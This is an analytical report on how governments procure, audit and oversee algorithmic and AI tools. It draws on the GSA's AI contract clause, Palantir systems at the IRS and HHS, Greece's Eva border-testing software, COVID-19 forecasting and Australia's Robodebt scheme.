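The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, has gone further by drafting standard terms. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for AI capabilities. After industry protests, GSA narrowed the clause in June to large language models that process government data, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

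GSA issued the final text of the clause in late September as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October and that contracting officers can choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

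*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) covers the terms on testing, logs and changes from a buyer's point of view.

| Subject | What the clause provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government can run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured | The contractor owes only "best efforts" to supply the tools and interfaces |
| Logs | For AI agents, a summary of recorded intermediate steps, sources retrieved and access by human reviewers | Covers only what the system already does and records |
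| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of a material change that makes outputs less accurate or weakens safeguards | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| New models | Access to the replacement alongside the old model, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | "Reasonable efforts"; weaker if another company withdraws the model |

The right to test the system as deployed is probably the most valuable of these terms, because it removes doubt about whether the vendor tested the same version that officials use. Notice of harmful changes is less useful for protecting individuals. Officials could use less accurate summaries for two months before the contractor discovered that an update had caused the problem, and the contractor could still meet the notice deadline.

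The clause also leaves out many of the tools that matter most for benefits and investigations. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It would usually cover a language model that summarises job applications, but it would not cover a conventional risk score or software that links records by name and birth date. It would cover Palantir's platforms only where an agency buys them through a GSA contract and the language model is a material feature.

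### What vendors objected to

Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft entirely, while most industry groups asked for revisions. According to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* (2026), the company argued that Congress had not given GSA the authority for such a rule, and that the law on commercial purchasing forbids GSA to demand terms beyond normal commercial practice. It expected agencies to buy its most valuable AI products through contracts outside GSA. If that happens, the clause could push some sensitive systems towards contracts with weaker terms.

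TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, had earlier objected to the March draft because of its cost, writing that contractors would have to build and maintain a separate product for the government. It expected this to deter new AI companies most.

Vendors have a better argument about control. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes Palantir's objection to answering for "every aspect" of another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, said its members cannot "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure" the draft required. A platform company that uses another developer's model can't inspect its internals, but it does control the records it sends to the model, the instructions it adds and the log of what comes back. An auditor would need all three to reconstruct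 a case. The final clause partly reflects this division, since it calls for recorded steps and disclaims any "faithful explanation" of the model's internal reasoning.

Some civil-liberties groups worried more about political pressure than about the burden on vendors. Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order. GSA removed most of that language but kept a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but objects that nobody knows what the ideological part means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version much less open to political misuse than the drafts. Officials could still use the testing right to press vendors over ideological content without anyone using it to check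 whether a model's case summaries are accurate.

### Who reads the logs

The IRS's privacy assessment of the Selection and Analytic Platform describes the controls on one Palantir system. The IRS owns the system and its data, and a contractor operates the system. IRS employees need a manager's approval to use it, can read but not change the data, and may not open their own or their relatives' accounts. The contractor's developers can read and change live data, which the IRS considers necessary to maintain the data feeds. They must test code changes on a separate copy before adding them to the live system. The system logs everyone's access, including the developers', and Palantir sends the logs to an IRS security unit, Enterprise Security Audit Trails.

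These controls against snooping and tampering are sensible but could be stronger, because Palantir itself passes on the logs of its developers' activity. The IRS lists the cloud provider as another possible source of logs, and comparing the two sets would help show whether any entries were missing.

The security unit looks for security problems, so it might well notice an employee who opened a neighbour's tax return, but it has no particular reason to notice that an investigator relied on a wrong link. The IRS checks incoming data by comparing row counts and checksums (short codes that change if a file is altered), which confirm that a file arrived whole but not that its contents are true. On the form, the IRS says that people can have their information corrected through other systems and any later proceedings.

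The same logs could support an accuracy audit, since the IRS can use them to recreate specific activities. An auditor would have to sample searches, see which records the investigator opened and compare them with the outcome of the case. This would be slow at present because agents keep case files in their own folders.

Logs can also show whom investigators search for, which concerns American Oversight more than accuracy does. Its director, Chioma Chukwu, asks "who it will be used against". The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that, at President Trump's direction, the Criminal Investigation division has shifted towards investigating "left-leaning groups". If managers have approved such an investigation, the searches would look authorised to an IRS security team. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be better placed to question the searches, but only if it could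 read the logs.

### Records requests and lawsuits

Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from freedom-of-information requests and spending databases. These requests produced the contract records on the IRS investigators' platform and the documents on its new data interface. On 15 July 2026, EPIC filed its request about the food-aid contracts, asking for the contracts, invoices, emails and any research on whether Palantir's software can identify fraud.

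American Oversight (2026) sued five agencies on 21 April for records on how they use personal data in Palantir systems. The defendants are the IRS, the Social Security Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Department of Homeland Security and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The group lists the case as open.

A successful records request can reveal that an agency never tested a tool, or that its contract contains no right to the logs. But the request usually comes after the agency has signed the contract, and for a short order like Starlight, the year may be nearly over before the records arrive.

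## Tools used in epidemic response

In an epidemic, officials have to allocate drugs, tests and vaccines within days, using late and incomplete data. A patient whose hospital runs out of a drug gets no notice and has no decision to appeal, and may never learn that a formula sent the supply elsewhere. Audits usually come too late to help. The US government stopped allocating remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, at the end of September 2020, and GAO reported on the data behind the allocation in August 2021. Someone therefore has to find mistakes while officials are still using the tool, usually by comparing its figures with other data or with what happens next.

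### Hospital data in HHS Protect

HHS launched HHS Protect in April 2020. American Oversight describes it as a hospital-data program that the administration created with Palantir. According to GAO's *COVID-19 HHS’s Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), the platform drew on more than 200 data sets from governments and industry. Hospitals, or states acting for them, reported occupied beds, COVID-19 patients, protective equipment and drug stocks. By June 2021 the reporting form had 116 questions, and hospitals had to answer more than 50 of them daily.

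HHS could change the form quickly, and often did. In summer 2020 the White House task force told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to add questions on remdesivir to its hospital reporting network within four days. CDC replied that it needed longer to comply with the law on collecting information from the public. In July HHS stopped accepting hospital capacity reports through CDC's network, partly because CDC needed more time and partly because the network's data were incomplete. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats asked GAO to investigate, warning that bypassing CDC left the data open to manipulation.

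The problems GAO described were mostly confusion and lack of time. Officials in one state said the platform had no document defining its terms when it launched. By another account, 80% of hospitals' questions to their state were about definitions, such as what counts as an intensive care bed. Small hospitals often had nobody to file reports on weekends.

Such gaps mattered because HHS used the reports to divide remdesivir among the states. Under the final version of the formula, each state received the drug in proportion to its share of the country's confirmed or suspected COVID-19 hospital patients over seven days. If a state has 2,000 of 40,000 patients, but hospitals treating a fifth of them don't report, its share falls from 5% to about 4%, and it receives 404 of 10,000 courses of treatment instead of 500. The other 96 go to other states, which have no reason to notice the error. The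 shares would still be right if every state underreported by the same proportion. Reporting improved after September 2020, when Medicare and Medicaid made it a condition of payment, but by then the remdesivir allocation was nearly over.

HHS had a better check on its shortage alerts. From October 2020, federal teams searched the data for hospitals short of beds, staff or supplies, and called the state before acting. HHS officials gave GAO approximate results for the period up to June 2021.

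| What happened after the alert | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| The state resolved the shortage | 1,500 |
| The federal government sent staff or supplies | 100 |
| HHS checked the information and found no action was needed | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,600 |

The last group could include real shortages that had already ended and shortages that never existed. Officials in one state told GAO that problems were over by the time HHS called. Officials in another said the data could show a false shortage because hospitals in the same group share supplies. Either way, the state had its own information, so a phone call was enough to prevent a wasted delivery. The figures don't include shortages the teams failed to spot.

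Officials relying on HHS Protect could have missed a shortage of hospital beds. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS COVID-19 data often diverges with state data* summarises an investigation by the journal Science, which found that HHS Protect showed 71% of Wisconsin's hospital beds filled on 16 November 2020, while another federal system showed 91%. Science's *Federal system tracking COVID-19 hospital beds gives poor data* reports that such gaps were common in Wisconsin, and that HHS Protect also differed from the state's own data and from what hospitals seemed to be experiencing.

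HHS told GAO that it screened the data for negative values, inconsistencies and anomalies. A plausible but wrong number, such as 71%, can pass all of these checks. HHS also corrected one state's figures after members of the public noticed that they differed from the state's dashboard. The public could notice this only because HHS published the figures. GAO interviewed officials and read guidance, but did not compare the data with hospital records.

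All three states that GAO interviewed relied on their own systems instead of HHS Protect. One received bed counts from its hospitals every ten minutes. HHS said at least five other states did use HHS Protect, and these states were probably the least able to detect its errors.

### Vaccine allocation in Tiberius

The government used a second Palantir platform, Tiberius, and a simpler formula to allocate vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, divided each week's doses among 64 states, territories and large cities by their share of the US adult population, according to the Department of War. Deacon Maddox, the programme's head of plans and analytics, called the algorithm simple in an account from the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force unit. His team entered manufacturing figures adjusted for risk, and state officials could see the results each Friday.

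Anyone with census figures could check this formula. A state with 2% of the country's adults should have received 2% of the doses. Air Force Medicine states that Tiberius held no personal health information or data that identified individuals, so it could not confuse two people as a benefit agency's platform might. The formula's weakness was that it gave equal doses to two states with equal numbers of adults, even if one had far more people over 75.

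Federal officials controlled the formula that divided coronavirus vaccine doses among 64 jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction decided which clinics and hospitals received its share. Emails released by American Oversight show that states did not have to use Tiberius to make that decision. San Jose Inside's *Where Do Coronavirus Vaccine Doses Go and Who Gets Them* describes separate federal, state and local formulas, and reports a call for agencies to disclose who owns the formulas and whether anyone audits them. People waiting for a dose could not easily tell which formula had given others priority.

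The vaccine and remdesivir formulas were both fixed rules, so OMB's present safeguards for high-impact AI would not cover either of them.

### Greece's Eva border-testing system

Greece reopened to tourists in summer 2020 with enough tests for only about one arrival in six. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes Eva, the software that Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built with the Greek government to choose whom to test. Eva ran at all 40 ports of entry from 6 August to 30 October 2020 and allocated about 5,400 tests a day in the peak season. Officials also used its estimates when they set travel rules for whole countries.

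Each household filled in a form at least a day before arriving, giving its country and region of origin and its members' age groups and gender. Eva sorted travellers into types and estimated the infection rate of each type from the previous two weeks of tests. Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw rate for a rarely tested country was mostly noise. Eva therefore blended it with the average for all types:

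estimate = [*S*/(*S* + *n*)] × average rate + [*n*/(*S* + *n*)] × observed rate.

Here *n* is the number of recent tests for that type, and *S* sets the weight given to the average. Suppose *S* is 300 and the average rate is 0.2%. If one of 50 travellers from a country tests positive, the observed rate is 2% but the estimate is 0.46%. If 60 of 3,000 do, the observed rate is again 2%, but the estimate is 1.84%.

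Bastani and colleagues chose this method partly because officials could follow it. They also tried a more complex machine-learning model and added a single invented positive case from one country to its data. The model's estimate for a second, apparently unrelated country fell by 81%, and its estimate for another rose by 504%. The second country's original estimate had been high enough for officials to consider new travel rules. Eva's types were just countries and a handful of regions, because its procedure for finding useful distinctions never selected age or gender.

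Eva gave each type an index that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about that rate. The index included uncertainty because testing only the types with the highest estimates would soon have left no recent data on the others, and Eva could have missed a new outbreak among them. The software assigned a test to the type with the highest index, recalculated that index and repeated the process until the day's tests ran out. It did not use a fixed split between likely and uncertain groups.

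Laboratories took one to two days to return results. Without new results, recalculation would have left an uncertain type with a high index, and that type would have received far too many tests. To prevent this, Eva counted each assigned test as if the expected result had already come back. For a type with an estimated rate *r*, it added *r* of a positive result and 1 − *r* of a negative one. This kept the estimate at *r* but reduced the uncertainty, so the next test could go to another type.

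Bastani and colleagues show the effect with data from 1 September 2020. With the adjustment, Eva tested nearly all travellers of a type with 2.89 infections per 1,000 and very few of a type with 0.54. Without it, Eva would have tested only about 30% of the riskier type and more than half of the safer one.

Testing apparently safe groups served the same purpose as investigating a sample of the benefit claims that a fraud tool has cleared. Eva could use the results to detect within days that a low estimate was wrong. Some of the team's collaborators at first considered these tests wasteful.

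### How much better than random testing?

Bastani and colleagues report that Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have in August and September, and 1.36 times as many off-peak. Because Eva ran at every port, they had no randomly tested group for comparison and had to estimate what random testing would have found.

As a simplified example of such an estimate, suppose 100,000 people arrive in Greece, which can test 20,000 of them. Among those tested, the infection rate is 0.5% in a high-risk group and 0.2% in a low-risk group.

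| | High-risk group | Low-risk group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Targeted tests | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections found | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Random tests | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections random testing would find | 20 | 32 | 52 |

Targeting finds 1.69 times as many infections as random testing. Most of the random tests would go to the low-risk group, whose estimated rate is based on only eight positive results. If chance had produced 12 positives instead, the estimated rate would be 0.3%, random testing would find 68 infections, and the ratio would fall to 1.35. Eva's estimate is more stable because it draws on roughly 300,000 tests in the peak season, but it also depends on the groups that Eva tested least.

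Random testing is also a weak baseline. Allocating tests by each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests is a stronger one, and it needs the same forms and equipment. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these methods in the peak season, but only about 1.1 times as many afterwards. Those gains are still useful for a country that could not buy more testing equipment in time. However, the figures measure infections found at the border, not cases Greece avoided, and the system's designers calculated them.

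### Forecasts that failed their tests

US forecasts of COVID-19 cases were much easier to check, because within weeks anyone could compare them with reported cases. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a consortium of research teams working with CDC, collected national, state and county forecasts. It combined them into an "ensemble" forecast by taking the median of the teams' predictions, and CDC began posting the results in August 2020.

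Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million of these forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. One of their measures was coverage, the share of reported numbers that fell inside the forecast ranges. Each range was meant to contain the reported number 95% of the time, so coverage should have been about 95%.

Coverage alone would reward a team for making every range enormous, so the researchers also used a score that penalises width. For a 95% range from *l* to *u*, the standard interval score is

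(*u* − *l*) + 40 × (the distance by which the reported number falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. Suppose a team predicts 800 to 1,200 cases. If the state reports 1,100, the score is 400, the width of the range. If it reports 1,500, which is 300 above the range, the score is 400 + 40 × 300, or 12,400. A less confident team that predicted 500 to 1,600 would score 1,100 in both cases. The weighted interval score used in the study combines the scores for several ranges with the error of the middle prediction, and gives wider ranges less weight.

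Lopez and colleagues compared each team's forecasts with a baseline that assumed weekly cases over the next month would match the latest week's. Only seven models beat it for the states and 11 for the country. The ensemble was among the best, but its ranges, like the others', were too narrow when cases changed quickly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the states' reported numbers, even one week ahead. Forecasts were least reliable when hospitals and officials most needed warning, because they generally predicted too few cases when an epidemic was growing and too many when it was shrinking.

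In September 2021, the leaders of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub dropped case forecasts for two to four weeks ahead from the official ensemble, along with hospital forecasts for more than two weeks ahead (Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2021). The Omicron variant then arrived, and in December 2021 CDC posted what Lopez and colleagues say was its last set of case forecasts. At every forecast horizon in that set, reported cases in most places fell outside the predicted range.

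CDC may have withdrawn the forecasts in stages. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* gives February 2022 as the end date. A January notice, HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), still presented case forecasts but warned of their "low reliability" and told readers not to use them to judge whether or when trends would change rapidly. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept producing case ensembles until February 2023, so researchers could continue studying them after CDC had stopped showing them to the public.

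This is a rare example of an agency measuring a tool's errors and withdrawing it because of them. CDC was also able to keep publishing death forecasts until March 2023. These were more accurate, partly because reported cases give advance notice of deaths. But more than a year passed between the first clear failure of the case forecasts and their withdrawal. A limit set in advance, such as a warning label whenever coverage drops below 80%, might have alerted readers sooner. In setting that limit, CDC would have had to count simultaneous failures across 50 states as closer to one failure than to 50, because a single national surge can cause them all.

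### What CDC discloses about its current tools

CDC later focused on forecasting hospital admissions. It paused these forecasts in May 2024 while the Hub updated its systems, according to CDC's *Previous COVID-19 Forecasts* (2024). CDC's *Behind the Model* shows the forecasts in use again that November, with an ensemble and a 95% range for the next two weeks. CDC also keeps a public database of its past forecasts, so outsiders can check their accuracy independently.

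They cannot do the same for software that CDC uses internally to join records or raise alerts. HHS's public AI inventory for fiscal year 2025 covers the whole department, including CDC, but HHS did not have to answer OMB's questions about testing and monitoring for any entry. CDC may publish such tests elsewhere. In its lawsuit over Palantir systems, American Oversight says CDC has not produced the records the group requested, which include contracts and policies on sharing sensitive data.

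## Robodebt in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government claimed welfare debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on a simple calculation called income averaging. Officials had evidence before the launch that the calculation was usually wrong, and lawyers and tribunal members kept objecting to it afterwards. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, which heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents.

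### How averaging created a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office's figures are less precise, because an employer reports a total for a period that may be the whole tax year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, used software to divide that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the software treated the excess as a debt.

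Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits, but her employer reports the A$26,000 as pay for the whole tax year.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

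If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule), the software would calculate that the agency had overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights. The department would demand A$5,200, plus a 10% penalty of A$520, though she owed nothing. Her reports and the tax record are both correct, and they appear to conflict only because of the averaging.

If the employer had given the exact dates, the software would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers only had to specify the tax year. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay throughout the period. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially likely to have uneven incomes because the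 academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

In 2014 the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to *Summary of the report*, the Attorney-General's Department's digest of the Royal Commission's findings. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but this result was reason enough to stop the project until someone had measured them.

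### What changed from earlier practice

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years. Under Robodebt it changed what happened after the software found a discrepancy.

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tax data | A reason to review the file | Enough to establish a debt unless the person disproved it |
| Gathering evidence | Staff checked the file, contacted the person and could question employers | The person had to explain the discrepancy, usually online |
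| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic if the person gave no acceptable alternative |
| Scale | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years in the first phase |

The new scale was about 14 times the old one for each tax year. The Royal Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money owed, because staff had picked the most suspicious files. The remaining discrepancies were therefore weaker evidence of debt, yet the department now checked them less carefully.

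People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond. Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, some to old addresses.

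Replying did not necessarily help, because the website asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total pay without warning them that the software would average that total. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. In a separate error, the software sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice.

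Human Services pointed out that about 80% of its initial letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, since the 80% includes people the department charged because they had not replied.

In February 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the government added a manual step before averaging could produce a debt. But the department's instructions still required staff to follow the same rule, so human review could not correct the error. Over the next three financial years, officials used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

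### Legal advice before the launch

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, asked its own lawyers about the idea in late 2014. They advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The legal magazine LSJ notes that there is no evidence the advice itself reached Human Services at the time, but Social Services passed on its objections in January 2015.

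The following month, Human Services told ministers in a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on 20 February. By 3 March officials had removed any mention of averaging from the proposal for Cabinet. They wrote that no legislation was required and that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme on that basis.

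The warning failed partly because one department had the legal advice while another designed the scheme. Once the word "averaging" was gone, Social Services could assume that Human Services had dropped the method. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had refrained from enquiring too closely. It also found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed within weeks. Officials had little incentive to raise the matter again because the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Making averaging lawful would have required a retrospective change to the benefit rules, and the Royal Commission thought Parliament and the public would have opposed it.

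Frontline staff noticed the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in early 2016 that the new process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly. She wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, a year later. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on 10 January 2017 and requested the government's legal advice, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Human Services had not yet obtained any advice on whether the scheme's use of averaging was lawful, although its acting secretary had requested it four days earlier. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped work on the advice because she was concerned the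 Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

Social Services had legal advice from 2014 but at first withheld it from the Ombudsman. It instead provided a new opinion, in which an in-house lawyer accepted averaging as a last resort without citing any legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman's staff asked about the 2015 briefing to ministers, officials also handed over the 2014 opinion. They falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet their concerns.

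This deception explains only part of the failure. By March the Ombudsman's office had two contradictory legal opinions and had drafted a passage on legality, but it left the passage out of its April report. In that report, it criticised technical faults and concluded that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good". If the office had reported that it could not settle the legal question, ministers would have lost their best defence.

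Human Services also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers that February. According to the Royal Commission, the consultants had almost finished a report describing the scheme's deficiencies when Campbell decided that the department should not receive it.

### Tribunal rulings that changed only individual cases

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging was unlawful, and ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases from 2016 onwards the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. In another 114 cases it accepted averaging, but the Royal Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law.

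Human Services obeyed each ruling in the individual case, for instance by recalculating the debt from other evidence, but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other claimants could not cite them. By not appealing, the department avoided a ruling at the appeal level, where decisions were public and had wider influence.

The tribunal also heard from very few of the people affected. The 431 rulings amount to about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. The department did not explain in its debt notices how it had calculated the amount, so most recipients could not have known they had a good case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish social security rulings with significant legal conclusions, and that the agency bring them to senior officials' attention.

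Carney left the tribunal in September 2017, when the government did not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 he published an article against averaging, which helped persuade Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine a person's benefit. Social Services paid the firm but never asked for a final version, and the draft did not reach the minister. The Royal Commission recommended that officials either finalise such drafts within three months or record why they have not.

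### The concession in court

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a judgment would have been public and hard to ignore. The government's lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish that she owed anything. Human Services used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

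The Ombudsman was about to publish a follow-up report that discussed the scheme's legality. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and on 13 March he agreed to remove the discussion. Two weeks later Leon received the government lawyers' advice. The Royal Commission found that her statement to the Ombudsman was misleading and had no legal or factual basis, and that she did not correct it after the advice arrived.

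The department took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. On 24 September 2019, he advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period. The responsible minister learned of this advice on 29 October. By then a second claimant, Deanna Amato, had gone to court, and another lawyer had told the department that it had no properly arguable defence. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop basing debts solely on averaged tax data. The government then settled Amato's case and agreed to a court declaration against the method.

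The Solicitor-General reasoned much as the lawyers had in 2014, but the government now faced a case it expected to lose and could no longer dispose of the issue by cancelling one person's debt.

### Refunds and settlements

The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 it began refunding the money, and it wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement for a further A$112 million.

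Documents that emerged from the Royal Commission led two members of the class to seek to appeal that settlement in 2024. They argued that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which requires showing that the officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. Beach (2026) approved the agreement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

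People who repaid an unlawful debt can receive a fixed payment of A$1,750. If the government recovered nothing from them, people can receive A$1,000 by showing that the demand caused them a loss. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. If a debt contributed to someone's death, that person's partner and others close to them can claim for their own psychiatric illness. People receive nothing if their debts were based on income details they supplied themselves after a Robodebt letter. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

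About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). One objector told the court that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it. That concern seems justified, because the scheme had already penalised people for not answering letters. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it had hoped for.

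### The corruption inquiry

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reported. The NACC later reversed that decision and heard from more than 40 witnesses.

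On 11 March 2026, NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) names them as Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager who intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission's criticism of those two still stands, because poor administration does not always meet the legal definition of corruption.

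The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* quotes the NACC as explaining that key admissions from the investigation "are not admissible in criminal proceedings". The NACC also made no recommendations, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

### Whether Robodebt was an AI failure

Robodebt is a poor example of an AI failure, because its central calculation was division. Staff did this calculation by hand from July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch, and this manual work alone greatly increased the department's use of averaging. Automation greatly increased the harm by letting the department send thousands of letters a week with little staff time. But the main faults were an unlawful rule and the decision to make people disprove its results.

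Whether a system like Robodebt counts as AI affects which safeguards apply. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so a US agency could run a similar scheme without any of the minimum practices for high-impact AI. A benefit agency could also avoid these requirements by replacing a learned model with a cruder formula. The formula would at least be easier to check. A few payslips were enough to expose the flaw in Robodebt, while finding a flaw in a learned model, such as the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, can take specialist testing.

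Oversight duties that cover fixed rules could be limited to systems that significantly affect people's money or rights, whatever the technology, so that agencies would not have to assess every spreadsheet. Wider coverage alone would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt, because Human Services tested averaging in 2014 and went ahead despite the result. Someone outside the department also needed to see that result and have the power to act on it.

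### Reform by late 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made its recommendations about automated decisions in general, so it did not have to define AI. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework for these decisions. People would have a clear route to review, and agencies would explain their systems in plain language and let independent experts examine their "business rules and algorithms". The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems. Publishing the averaging rule would have let welfare lawyers challenge it from the start.

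The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, but Australia still has no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework, this time as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. If the framework covers only AI, it could leave out the kind of system that prompted the reform.

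In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations. The bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

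Some smaller changes have gone further. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which guides officials who commission new laws, states that a system that itself makes decisions under legislation needs express authority from Parliament. This could force open debate about a future scheme, but only if officials describe it honestly, which they did not do in 2015. The guidance also might not cover a system like the later version of Robodebt, in which an official carried out a manual step.

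The Royal Commission also recommended a legal duty for officials to assist the Ombudsman, and the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes a bill to create one. Agencies have sometimes been more open even without such a duty. In February 2023, while the Royal Commission was sitting, Services Australia (the successor to Human Services) and Social Services told the Ombudsman about a separate problem with how they had apportioned income. Anderson's *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness* reports that Services Australia paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it sought legal advice. Tribunal decisions had helped raise the issue, and this time the agencies acted on the wider problem as well as the individual cases.

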